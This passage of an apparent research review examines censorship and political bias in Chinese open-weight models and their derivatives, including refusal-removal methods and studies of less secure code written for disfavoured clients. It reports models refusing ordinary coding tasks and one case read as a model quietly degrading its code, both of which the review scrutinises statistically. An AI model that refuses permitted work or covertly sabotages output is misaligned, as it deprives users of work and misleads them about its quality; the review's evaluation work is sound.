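| Training on unrelated honesty examples | 52.0 | 32.9% | 40.2 | 37.0% |
| Continuing plain text instead of a chat | 62.9 | 16.9% | 34.8 | 29.4% |
| Sixteen truthful answers shown first | 66.1 | 20.7% | 25.8 | 48.4% |

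No method worked best on both models. Removing the refusal direction from the smaller model nearly eliminated refusals but increased falsehoods, which is another reason not to treat a drop in refusals as a success.

The sixteen truthful answers were the model's own responses to general-knowledge questions. Random chat answers also helped, so much of the effect probably came from filling the conversation with other material rather than from showing the model honest answers. Ordinary chat training had a similar benefit, but training on DeepSeek's answers to the same chat questions made the model less honest.

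In the plain-text method, the researchers dropped the formatting that marks a conversation and gave the model a document to continue, in which a "censored Chinese AI" gives an official answer and an "Unbiased AI" is about to give a better one. This setup invites criticism of China, which a model might supply whether or not it is true. The facts are specific enough that lucky guesses are unlikely, but it would be useful to check whether the same document also leads models to endorse false accusations.

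Casademunt and colleagues then tried the two strongest prompting methods on much larger models.

| Model | Honesty score: normal → after 16 examples | Answers with a falsehood: normal → after 16 examples | Facts recovered normally | After 16 examples | With plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 15.3 → 76.9 | 37.6% → 13.1% | 26.1% | 92.0% | 86.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 26.9 → 74.6 | 43.9% → 17.7% | 41.3% | 87.4% | 91.7% |
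| Qwen3.5-397B | 27.1 → 50.5 | 43.8% → 31.0% | 39.5% | 67.2% | 80.5% |

DeepSeek-R1-0528 had the lowest honesty score of the three models and recovered the most facts once given the examples. All three evidently contain far more information than their normal answers include. Under normal conditions, they refused 16% to 20% of the time and gave answers containing a falsehood about twice as often.

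These rates do not describe everyday use, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that produced falsehoods in Qwen3-32B. This also made them less likely to include questions that a model always refuses. What counts as a fact depends on the output of two American companies' models, although most of the examples are matters of public record.

The team also tested whether it could detect false answers without correcting them. Its measure was balanced accuracy, which would be 50% for random guessing:

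Balanced accuracy = (share of false answers flagged + share of truthful answers passed) ÷ 2

The best simple method was to show the censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, and ask whether it was accurate. Qwen3-32B flagged 80.9% of its false answers and passed 91.7% of its truthful ones, for a balanced accuracy of 86.3%. GPT-4.1-mini reached 91.8% on the same answers. The smaller Qwen model scored 83.2%.

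Asking a model to confess was less reliable. Qwen3-32B scored 75.3%, but the smaller model scored 34.4%, because it confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones. A probe trained on unrelated true-or-false instructions scored 71.3% on the larger model and 82.7% on the smaller one. The researchers left out answers where their measures of honesty disagreed, so all these figures would probably be lower with those answers included.

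Casademunt and colleagues call the false answers lies. Their results show that a model can give a false answer despite containing information that contradicts it, and that the model can often identify the answer as false.

### Comparing features in Qwen and Llama

Most of these methods require testers to know in advance which subjects to ask about. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) tried to find differences between two models without specifying a subject. A crosscoder is an additional network that learns to break two models' activations into shared building blocks called features, some of which correspond to recognizable ideas. The researchers modified the design to reserve some features for each model alone, then trained it on 100 million pairs of activations from Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

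One of the features found only in Qwen corresponds to alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and one found only in Llama corresponds to American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is uniquely great. To check these labels, researchers steered each model along its feature on 30 prompts, and Claude Opus 4.1 graded the answers. Strengthening the first feature made Qwen more supportive of the Party, and strengthening the second made Llama assert American superiority. Each feature had almost no effect in the other model.

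The evidence is stronger for Qwen than for Llama. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen, and weakening its feature produced a more truthful answer, which is good evidence that the feature contributes to Qwen's ordinary censorship. Weakening Llama's feature produced no interpretable change, and its normal answer in the published example was already balanced. Amplifying the feature can evidently make Llama produce American exceptionalism, but the experiment does not show that the feature slants its usual answers. The two findings therefore do not prove that both models carry equivalent national propaganda.

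The Qwen result was also more repeatable, with the pro-Party feature appearing in all five training runs and the American one in four. Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that most features assigned to a single model do not reflect a meaningful difference in behavior. They had also expected to find political features because of earlier research, and they filtered the list for potentially concerning features before testing. The method therefore produces leads that researchers must then test.

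Jiralerspong and Bricken's work casts doubt on Frank's explanation for Qwen3-8B's wrong answers. When they weakened a different direction in the same model, it gave a more truthful account of Tiananmen. The model's knowledge of the event is probably separable from its censorship, and Frank's intervention may have been too blunt.

Jiralerspong and Bricken found a similar pro-Party feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. This is only a partial replication, because DeepSeek made that model by distilling R1-0528 into a Qwen3 model, and the feature could have come from either. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) provide some independent support using a different technique. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, they trained a reference model to imitate Qwen2.5-7B's activations on ordinary prompts, then ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the two models still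 differed. The groups related to political censorship ranked well above what would be expected by chance.

Neither kind of comparison shows where the difference came from. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about whether explicit training or the composition of the data produced the features they found. Comparing Qwen3-8B with its own base model could help answer that, but their method performed poorly in preliminary experiments that compared a base model with its later versions.

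## R1-1776 and other models built from censored ones

Companies rarely build products on an open-weight model as released. They retrain it for their own language or purpose, compress it to run more cheaply, or train another model on its answers. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) cites an estimate that 70% of newly retrained models now start from a Chinese one. Thomson Reuters' in-house model, for example, is derived from Qwen. Customers may not know which model a product was built from, so it matters whether the derived model keeps the original's political behavior.

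### Perplexity's "decensored" R1

Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 to answer the questions the original avoided. It named the result R1-1776, after the year of the Declaration of Independence, and marketed it as "decensored". According to Rager and colleagues, Perplexity tested the model on a fixed set of questions and found it free of political censorship.

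Rager and colleagues then ran their crawler on the 70-billion-weight version, Perplexity's counterpart to the model DeepSeek made by distilling R1 into Llama. They compared a copy that stores each weight in 16 bits with a quantized copy that uses 8. The 16-bit copy refused none of the topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. The 8-bit copy refused ten of the twelve groups of these topics, including Taiwan and Tibet, human rights, censorship and the Covid-19 pandemic, and discussed only the other two, protests and "subversive content".

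Rager and colleagues asked each copy to explain what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, and the project page shows the responses. The 16-bit copy reasoned first, then described demonstrations led by students, intellectuals and workers. The 8-bit copy left its reasoning empty and replied "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question", the same sentence R1 uses.

Rager and colleagues saw similar refusals through Perplexity's public API. A Perplexity engineer confirmed to them that the API served customers the 8-bit quantized version, although the company had evaluated the 16-bit version during development. That evaluation may have been accurate for the 16-bit version. Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025.

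### How rounding could bring a refusal back

Rager and colleagues did not test why the two copies differ, so any explanation is conjecture. But the arithmetic of quantization is well understood, and it limits the possible causes.

An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values. In a common method, software takes a block of weights, finds the largest absolute value *M* among them, and rounds every weight *w* in the block to a whole number of equal steps:

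Step size *s* = *M* ÷ 127

Stored weight = *s* × (*w* ÷ *s*, rounded to the nearest whole number)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the largest weight in a block is 0.5, which makes each step about 0.0039. DeepSeek's training left one weight at 0.0985, and Perplexity's retraining moved it to 0.0995. Both values round to 25 steps, or 0.0984, so quantization erases the change. If that happened to every weight, the quantized R1-1776 would be identical to a quantized copy of DeepSeek's model.

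Rounding doesn't erase the change to every weight. The change in this example is about a quarter of a rounding step, so about one weight in four would cross a rounding boundary and move by a whole step, four times as far as Perplexity intended. On average, rounding preserves the retraining but adds a lot of noise, so "rounding erases small changes" is too simple an explanation by itself.

A second assumption would fill the gap, namely that Perplexity's retraining left R1's tendency to refuse largely in place and only just outweighed it. A little noise could then be enough to make the model refuse again. If so, the 16-bit copy should already assign a noticeable probability to refusing these questions, even though it rarely does, and anyone with the weights could measure that probability.

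A more mundane explanation would be that someone made the 8-bit copy from DeepSeek's weights by mistake, since such a copy would also refuse. The crawl is weak evidence against this. DeepSeek's model refused all twelve groups of topics, as well as several non-political ones, such as academic dishonesty, that the 8-bit R1-1776 answered, but crawls vary from run to run.

Rager and colleagues cite another paper for the idea that quantization can restore behavior that developers removed, but its title describes a deliberate attack on quantized models. An attacker can choose weights so that a model misbehaves after rounding, but that is little evidence of how often this happens by accident. R1-1776 is one accidental case.

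### Japanese models built on Qwen

Perplexity set out to remove the censorship, but most companies that retrain a Chinese model have some other aim, such as improving its Japanese. In *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) found 19 open-weight models that six Japanese companies had built from Qwen or DeepSeek models by the end of July 2025. Some had been entered in Japanese government projects as "domestic base models", a label Ito and Takaguchi think calls for caution.

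Researchers tested four of the derivative models, all built on Qwen, alongside 17 Chinese models and four from Meta's Llama series. The 300 questions came from a practice test for China's safety assessment, written by the China Electronics Standardization Institute and Fudan University. The questions cover the overthrow of the socialist system, harm to China's security and image, and separatism. A program searched the answers for phrases such as "I cannot answer", which it counted as refusals, and "as an AI language model", which it counted as reservations.

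| Models | Number | Average share refused or answered with a reservation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 17 | 40.7% | 0% to 67.0% |
| Qwen models among these | 9 | 54.2% | 29.7% to 67.0% |
| Japanese models derived from Qwen | 4 | 11.7% | 0% to 35.7% |
| Llama | 4 | 5.8% | 0% to 21.3% |

The Qwen average is the better comparison because all four Japanese models descend from Qwen. Their scores average 11.7% but vary widely. Two scored 0%, one scored 11%, and one scored 35.7%, which is higher than two of the Qwen models.

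Counting refusal phrases does not detect answers that repeat the Chinese government's position, which the two Japanese models that sometimes refused also gave. Asked about Taiwan, one called the island "an inseparable part of China". The other called the Uyghur independence movement "illegal, violent and destructive". Ito and Takaguchi also read individual answers from the two models that scored 0% and confirmed that these models had lost much of Qwen's political character.

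Some of the refusals have little to do with Chinese politics. For example, one question asks how to use false information to win support for Uyghur independence, and a cautious model from any country might refuse to help with disinformation. Llama 2 13B refused 21.3% of the questions and accounts for nearly all of the Llama models' average refusal rate.

The companies trained all four models further on Japanese text, so that training alone can't explain why two changed so much more than the other two. Ito and Takaguchi don't identify the cause. One possibility is that some companies started from a base model and others from a version that Alibaba had already trained to refuse. The list of 19 includes both kinds, but Ito and Takaguchi don't name the four they tested.

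They also asked everything in Chinese, but a Japanese company's customers will mostly write in Japanese, and the language could affect how much a model censors. SpeechMap's tests of the Qwen3 models in May 2025 found the most thorough censorship in Chinese, some in English and patchy censorship in Finnish, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026).

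### Models that decide what other models may do

Many companies use small "decision models" to judge whether an AI system should answer a request, run a search or take an action. If an app's decision model was built from Qwen, it could block a question about Xinjiang even if an American model writes all the app's answers.

*Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) reports tests of 17 decision models that eight suppliers built on Qwen. Hirundo, a company that modifies open-weight models and publishes the modified versions, ran the tests using 496 matched pairs of requests. Each pair had one request about China and one about a comparable event, person or group elsewhere. The gap is how much more restrictive a model was towards the request about China, on a scale of 0 to 100. Grouping the results by underlying Qwen model shows how much the suppliers' own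 work matters.

| Qwen model underneath | Decision models tested | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 | +1.3 | +11.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 | +11.6 | +18.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5 | +11.4 | +20.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 1 | +12.6 | +12.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5 | +10.1 | +23.1 |

All 17 gaps are in the same direction, and 16 of them exceed 10 points. OpenAI's decision model scored −0.2 on the same pairs, and Google's scored +5.1. This is good evidence that the 17 models inherited something from Qwen. Two of the 17 came from Perplexity, the company behind R1-1776, and had gaps of 16.0 and 14.1 points.

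Leybovich goes further and writes that the bias comes from Qwen, not from the suppliers' data. The table fits that claim less well. Two models built on Qwen3.5-2B differ by almost 10 points, and each of the three vLLM Semantic Router models had the largest gap among models built on the same Qwen model. Hirundo ran each model with its supplier's own setup, so either the training of these three models or the instructions that come with them must have added to the bias from Qwen. Leybovich does allow that one supplier, AutoTrust, may have added some bias itself.

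Hirundo also released a patched version of each of the 17 models. The patch reduced the gap by 46% to 82% in the 16 models where it was sizable, and no model lost more than one point on a public accuracy test of 110,520 requests.

### Distilling DeepSeek into an American model

CTGT, a company that studies how models work internally, tested whether distillation passes on censorship when the teacher model's outputs have nothing to do with politics. A CTGT representative with the username cgorlla described the test in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, posted on Hacker News in the summer of 2026.

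The teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the students were OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models. CTGT trained the students on financial problems, with no politically sensitive material about China. It then tested the teacher and students with LineageEval, a set of 152 matched pairs that it has released with its code. One pair matches the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine in 1932–33. Four LLM judges from different companies scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores correlated closely with 96 human scores (0.948). CTGT hosted the weights itself because a commercial service had blocked some of the questions.

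On the main political pairs, DeepSeek's scores for the Chinese and non-Chinese questions differed by 45.45 points. Every student model stayed within one point of the GPT-OSS model it started from.

The result is a little more informative than several readers thought. They called it obvious because a model trained only on finance has no occasion to learn about Tiananmen. But in experiments on "subliminal learning", a model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. The effect depended on the two models having the same starting weights. DeepSeek and GPT-OSS don't, so cgorlla expected no transfer, and the test confirmed this. CTGT plans to repeat the test with a Chinese teacher and a Qwen student, where transfer is more likely.

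Another critic fairly objected that the title is too broad, since distillation can cover any subject and this test covered only one. The training also used only a couple of hundred prompts, according to a passage the critic quoted from CTGT's account. For the finance model it eventually released, CTGT used GPT-OSS-120B as its own teacher instead of DeepSeek, because that worked well enough.

The result helps explain the conflicting reports about DeepSeek's own distilled models. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) found censorship "far less consistent" in the small versions than in the online service. Naseh and colleagues measured almost none in English, but Rager and colleagues' crawl of the 70-billion-weight version found many refusals, mostly in Chinese. These distilled models differed in the model they started from and in what the teacher's examples covered.

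| Distillation | Starting model | Chinese politics in the training examples | Censorship afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTGT's finance models | GPT-OSS | None | No more than before |
| DeepSeek's 70-billion-weight model | Llama 3.3 | Not disclosed | Refusals on many subjects in the crawl; 0.15% of English prompts in *R1dacted* |
| Naseh and colleagues' Taiwan experiment | A small Qwen model | Ten censored answers added to 1,000 examples | 82% of new questions about Taiwan |

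The third row suggests that very little political material is needed to produce refusals. Rager and colleagues note that R1's own training tasks were mostly logic, reasoning and coding. If DeepSeek distilled its smaller models on similar material, a few political examples, perhaps mostly in Chinese, could have produced refusals in Chinese and hardly any in English. Only DeepSeek knows whether its data contained such examples. The starting model also matters, because Llama did not refuse to discuss these subjects before DeepSeek trained it, whereas a Qwen model may already have its own political training, which a few examples could strengthen.

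A company that distills a Chinese model can therefore learn more from searching its training examples for political subjects than from knowing which country the teacher model came from. The search should include refusals and stock phrases, since ten of them may be enough to pass censorship on to the new model.

### Three tests of Qwen in October 2026

On October 2, 2026, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported that, according to researchers, Qwen does not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. Hirundo published tests of Qwen later that month, but no evidence connects them with the analysis CBS covered, so this report treats them as separate findings.

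The CBS report's conclusion that Qwen is "programmed for censorship" is also too broad, because tests of a model's answers don't reveal what caused them. Qwen is also a family of models. In August 2025, Ito and Takaguchi counted 333 published Qwen models, and the ones they tested refused between 30% and 67% of the same questions.

*Qwen Political Bias Persists in Uncensored Models* (Mills, 2026) describes a test by Hirundo in which a Qwen model denied that forced-labor camps for Uyghurs exist and deflected questions about Tiananmen. Nearly nine in ten of its political answers showed censorship, bias or propaganda. Mills concludes that removing a model's refusals exposes its political slant. But Mills does not indicate that the tested model had its refusals removed, so the test is not evidence for that conclusion.

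The conclusion may still be right. In earlier experiments by Casademunt and colleagues, suppressing refusals in a small Qwen model increased the falsehoods in its answers. An "uncensored" Qwen that no longer declines requests may still give an inaccurate account of Xinjiang.

Hirundo and another company, Interpretic AI, say they can remove the slant as well. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* compares their results.

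| | Interpretic AI | Hirundo |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
| Questions | 113 sensitive ones from Pan and Xu's set, asked in Chinese | 500 that Hirundo wrote itself |
| Judged censored or slanted before | 98 (86.7%) | 46.6% |
| After | 4 (3.5%) | 4.0% |
| Description of the change | "Targeted weight edit" | Further training to make the model forget a behavior |

Changes this large can't be due to chance, but they don't establish that the models now tell the truth. Interpretic used an unnamed LLM judge, mentions no human checks, and has published neither a paper nor code. It also warns that a substantive answer isn't necessarily correct. In Frank's experiment on Qwen3-8B, for example, descriptions of the wrong events replaced refusals.

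Both companies publish the modified models they tested, so both have an interest in a high score before the change and a low one after it. Hirundo also earns money from evaluating and repairing models, and it wrote its own questions. The figures may still be correct, but no outside group had replicated either result by November 1, and Alibaba's Qwen team had not responded.

Replication would not be difficult, because the original and modified weights are both public. An outside tester could write new matched questions, ask them in several languages and check the answers against known facts, as Casademunt and colleagues did. Perplexity's experience suggests that the compressed copies are worth testing too, since many people will run those.

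## Code written for politically disfavored clients

Since November 2025, three companies have reported that Chinese models write less secure code when the prompt names certain clients, such as a Tibetan company or the US government. Two researchers tried to reproduce the first result and could not. Where the companies give rates, the gaps are 8 to 15 percentage points. These are much smaller than the gaps in refusals of political questions, so sample sizes and exact prompt wording matter more.

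### DeepSeek-R1 and a client in Tibet

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests of the full R1, which the security company ran from the raw weights to exclude any filter in DeepSeek's app or API. Its researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten categories, such as databases, web development and cryptography, and gave R1 the same tasks under different system prompts. The plain prompt was "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". Other versions added a kind of client, a place or group, or both, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". R1 attempted each task five times with each of the 121 prompts, producing 30,250 answers.

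An LLM judge scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human graded 85 of the answers by the same rules, and the judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

R1's answers contained vulnerable code 19% of the time with the plain prompt and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though the relative increase is 43%. It also reports that mentioning Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code, but it does not publish the rates for the other 119 versions of the prompt.

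When R1 was asked to write PHP code to handle PayPal transactions for a financial institution in Tibet, it put secret values directly in the code, extracted users' data insecurely and produced invalid PHP, while assuring the user that the code followed "PayPal's best practices". When the prompt didn't mention Tibet, R1's code was secure. In a second example, R1 built a web app for Uyghurs with a sign-up form and an admin panel but never checked whether visitors had logged in, so anyone could open the panel. Every repetition had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely. A website for a football fan club had milder flaws. However, CrowdStrike included several known triggers in the Uyghur prompt, so this example is weak evidence about the effect of a single name.

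The evidence on refusals is stronger. R1 refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, R1's reasoning trace contained a statement that the group was sensitive, a decision to focus on the technical side, and a detailed plan, often with pieces of code. R1 then answered, "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request." CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch" and concludes that it must be in the weights.

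By contrast, R1's censored answers in *R1dacted* had empty reasoning traces. A sensitive name alone did not seem to trigger censorship there, whereas here naming the client on an ordinary coding job was enough to change the model's behavior.

### Could the difference be chance?

Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers (50 tasks × 5 attempts), and 27.2% is exactly 68 out of 250. The usual test calculates *z*, the difference between two rates divided by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance. In the formula, 0.231 is the average of the two rates, and 0.769 is one minus that average.

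*z* = (0.272 − 0.190) ÷ √(2 × 0.231 × 0.769 ÷ 250) = 0.082 ÷ 0.0377 ≈ 2.2

If the client made no difference, a *z* this far from zero would occur about 3% of the time. That is below the usual 5% threshold and would be reasonable evidence of an effect if CrowdStrike had planned only this comparison.

But CrowdStrike could compare 120 versions with the plain prompt. Even if none had an effect, one or two would be expected to show an increase this large by chance. The simplest safeguard, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. For 120 comparisons, it requires a *z* of about 3.5, so R1's rate would have to rise from 19% to about 33%. The Tibet result falls well short of that. It is probably the largest increase CrowdStrike found, because the article's introduction puts the effect at "up to 50%".

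CrowdStrike probably has the data for a much better test. Its list of clients and places gives 121 versions if the 13 named organizations, such as CrowdStrike, appeared without a place and every other kind of client appeared with each place. In that case, Tibet appeared in 12 versions and 3,000 answers. Comparing these with the 3,000 answers for the same clients without a place would reduce the margin of error to about two points. CrowdStrike may have pooled its results this way before calling several triggers significant, but it does not give the totals or name the test.

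The 250 answers are also not independent. A model that stores passwords safely on its first attempt will probably do so on its second. The correlation between attempts at the same task, *ρ*, is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree.

Effective number of answers = 250 ÷ (1 + 4*ρ*)

If *ρ* were 0.5, the 250 answers would carry as much information as 83 independent ones, and *z* would fall to about 1.3. But R1 attempted the same 50 tasks for every client, so differences in task difficulty partly cancel out, making the comparison more precise. Comparing the two prompts task by task would account for both effects, but CrowdStrike has not published results for each task.

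If the judge's 9% error rate is the same for every client, its errors tend to hide a real gap between clients rather than create a false one. The errors could create a false gap if the judge were harsher on code that mentioned Uyghurs or Tibet, and CrowdStrike does not mention removing such names before grading.

### A replication that found nothing

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, Kroiz and Singh describe four attempts to reproduce CrowdStrike's result. They did the work in MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers.

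1. They gave R1 20 tasks, five times each, with two of CrowdStrike's most prominent triggers and a control. An LLM judge scored the code from 1 to 5.
2. They replaced the score with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the code was open to SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into an ordinary input field.
3. They tested whether R1 became worse at programming in general, using standard coding problems and repairs to existing software.
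4. They ran the two triggers and a control on 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a security test by Meta and CrowdStrike that uses static analysis, which searches code for known flaws without running it.

Kroiz and Singh saw no noticeable difference between the triggers and the control in any security test, and the triggers did not make R1 worse at programming. They warn that their approach may be at fault, since they have no background in security and CrowdStrike's article omits many details of its experiment.

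The first test was too small to contradict CrowdStrike. With 100 answers per condition, the observed gap has to exceed about 12 percentage points to count as significant. If CrowdStrike's rates of 19% and 27.2% were correct, the test would find a gap that large only about 28% of the time. Detecting the difference 80% of the time would take about 410 answers per condition, or more if repeated attempts closely resemble each other.

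The judge also rated 85% of R1's programs as vulnerable without any trigger, which left little room for the rate to rise. If a trigger raised the odds of a flaw by the same factor as in CrowdStrike's test, the rate would rise only to 90%, and the chance of detecting that increase would be under 20%. One reader suspected a faulty grader, then read the programs and agreed that they were insecure. Kroiz and Singh counted any score of 3 or more as vulnerable, so CrowdStrike's much lower baseline of 19% may be due to a higher cutoff or easier tasks.

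Their results are harder to reconcile with CrowdStrike's finding on refusals. R1 repaired software for a fictional company that was "Falun Gong-based" and aimed to promote the movement's ideology. It refused only when the prompt added that the company was affiliated with "a Falun Gong terrorist group". If R1 had refused 45% of these requests, a couple of dozen attempts would almost certainly have revealed it. But the tasks differed, and R1 may be more willing to repair existing software than to write something new for Falun Gong.

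### Which words in the prompt matter?

CrowdStrike's main comparison is between a prompt about an industrial control system in Tibet and a plain prompt that mentions neither Tibet nor such a system. Many industrial control systems run old software, so R1 might write less modern code for one wherever it was. The right comparison is with an industrial control system in the United States or in no stated place. CrowdStrike included both in its list of prompts but has not published the rate for either.

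Nonpolitical context can affect code security. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Vechev, 2026) reports that AI agents write vulnerable code more often when the project already contains insecure code. On 96 tasks that involved building a new application beside existing ones, insecure existing applications reduced the share of correct and secure results by 3.4% on average. In real C and C++ projects, the average gap between secure and insecure surrounding code reached 35.4%. Telling the agents to be careful about security reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. A client's description could therefore affect code through ordinary associations with that kind of work, so the control prompt needs to describe a similar client.

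Booz Allen, a consulting firm and US government contractor, tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in May 2026. Its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), gives the change in each model's vulnerability score when the client was the US government rather than unspecified. The refusal rates in the table come from a separate set of US government tasks on subjects sensitive in China. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* matches those rates to the models.

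| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US government client | China-related tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

The first column contains relative changes in a score, so it can't be compared with CrowdStrike's percentages of vulnerable programs. Booz Allen says it scored each program by several independent methods, but the published charts include no margins of error. It says it repeated each test at most 15 times. If each group had 15 programs, and the number of flaws per program varied randomly around an average of two, the margin of error on the change would be about 50%, and only Qwen3-Coder's result would exceed it.

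Booz Allen also gave vulnerability scores to only 1,016 of the 3,389 test runs listed in its technical appendix, while the main report gives "more than 2,800" trials. Spread evenly over five models and 27 descriptions of the client, the scored runs amount to between seven and eight programs for each combination. The appendix attributes the missing scores to refusals, but refusals can't explain all of them. The five refusal rates in the table average 35%, and they come from tasks chosen to provoke refusals, whereas 70% of all runs went unscored. Some runs may have had no new code to score, because the study also asked models to audit existing programs. Refusals can also distort the comparison, because if a model refuses one client's hardest requests, only its easier work for that client is scored.

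Another problem is that the amount of security detail in the prompts varies. Some follow CrowdStrike in adding a short phrase, such as "for a United States federal agency", to a plain instruction. Others give the model a whole background. The neutral engineer's background is two sentences long and does not mention security. The American engineer builds classified systems for a defense contractor, has to meet named government security standards, faces rigorous reviews and takes pride in "hardened, production-grade code".

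Any competent model should write safer code for the second engineer, which could explain Claude's 18% improvement. It would also make Qwen3-Coder's 130% increase more surprising, because its code would have become worse despite a request for better code. But it isn't clear which kind of prompt produced these figures. The example with the chart uses a short phrase, but according to the appendix, the tests of writing, auditing and modifying code used full backgrounds instead.

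The appendix also describes a Chinese engineer with nearly the same background as the American one, except that the standards are Chinese. Comparing the two would isolate the effect of the country much better. The published charts compare the US government only with an unnamed client, so they can't show whether Qwen3-Coder would also write worse code for the Chinese government.

### The China and Russia versions

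Booz Allen used closely matched prompts to study refusals. One prompt asked for a tool to detect Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, and its counterpart asked for a tool to detect the Russian group Cozy Bear. A general avoidance of cybersecurity or the US government would not explain why a model refused only the first. The appendix lists 20 prompts, 11 about China and nine about Russia. The two China prompts without a Russian counterpart ask for an app for whistleblowers and a communications app for the Uyghur diaspora.

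According to the appendix, every Chinese company's model complied with the Russian version of the tasks and refused the Chinese version "in all cases". But the same document charts refusal rates as low as 8% for DeepSeek, so DeepSeek must have completed most of the tasks. The appendix also says that the pattern held for all five vendors, which would include Anthropic, whose model refused 2%. The rates are probably more reliable than the description. They suggest that the Chinese models other than DeepSeek refused such work much more often than Claude did. Booz Allen gives no separate rates for the Russian tasks, so the difference in refusal rates between the Russian and Chinese tasks is unknown.

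The reasoning traces offer more direct evidence about some refusals. DeepSeek V4-Pro declined to write a web app for a Falun Gong organization, citing China's ban on the group. MiniMax M2.5 cited a rule against military assistance but still wrote the requested air-defense code. That code tried to load six software packages that do not exist, and a scanner flagged more problems in it than in any of MiniMax's other answers to provocative prompts. Booz Allen interprets this as the model quietly degrading its work after invoking a rule. However, this is one program, and air-defense software is difficult to write, so the example does not establish a link between the rule and the errors.

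Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Fox News that Booz Allen's stronger claims were not fully supported. He objected that the prompts contained unnecessary political and institutional keywords, such as a mention of the FBI, which a real government employee would be unlikely to include. He also argued that Booz Allen had not published enough evidence to verify what caused the differences or to generalize to all Chinese models. Booz Allen replied that adding specific context is good practice in security testing.

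The objection about keywords is weaker for coding agents, which read far more than the user's request. Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher, pointed out in the same article that an existing project often has a license notice naming the company or agency that owns it. An agent could identify the client from that notice even if no prompt named it. None of the four code studies tested this.

Olejnik's doubts about generalizing are well founded. Booz Allen writes that Chinese models produced less secure code in general, but one of them, Kimi K2.5, had the lowest vulnerability score of all five models, including Claude. A company representative also told Fox News that the team had used the Chinese models online instead of running them locally, although the report lists locally hosted models among the things the team varied. Filters on an online service could have added to the refusals but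 are less likely to have caused the insecure code. A hidden system prompt might have affected both.

### Attacking the finished apps

Hirundo, the company behind the patched decision models, tested a narrower question with better measurements. In October 2026, Luria described asking Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct to write a web service where users could register, log in and store a private secret. Hirundo ran the weights itself and changed only the phrase identifying the client. It requested 190 apps each for a US defense contractor, a Chinese defense contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group. It also made 380 neutral requests, half with no client named and half for a football fan club.

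Hirundo then ran the apps and attacked them using BaxBench, a public benchmark with ready-made attacks from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar. An app counted as hackable if at least one attack worked, so the results did not depend on a judge's opinion of the code. Hirundo included apps that failed BaxBench's full functionality tests because a model this small writes few that pass. Its rates are therefore not comparable with the benchmark's public rankings.

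The attacks broke into 70% of the apps for the US contractor and 59% of those for the Chinese one. For the Hong Kong group, Hirundo measured a narrower failure, in which any logged-in user could read everyone else's secrets. It occurred in almost 47% of the group's apps and about 37% of the neutral ones, according to SecurityLab (2026), a Russian news site. The faulty apps checked that a user had logged in but not that the requested secret belonged to that user.

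Hirundo also ran a smaller test with a system prompt that told the model to follow security best practices. Of the apps for the US contractor, 74% were hackable, compared with 59% for neutral clients.

The two defense contractors are the most closely matched clients in any of these studies, because they differ only in nationality. The attacks also exposed flaws that an automated scan missed. According to SecurityLab, Hirundo scanned 1,840 apps with Semgrep, using rules from PurpleLlama, Meta's collection of AI security tools. The scan flagged two apps, while the attacks succeeded against 1,144. CyberSecEval belongs to the same collection, so the static analysis in Kroiz and Singh's fourth test may have missed similar flaws.

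Hirundo's results for the original model are individually statistically significant, but only narrowly. The *z* values below are calculated from the rounded percentages, on the assumption that every requested app was counted.

| Comparison | Outcome | Original model | *z* | After Hirundo's retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese defense contractors | Hackable | 70% and 59% | 2.2 | 56% and 55% |
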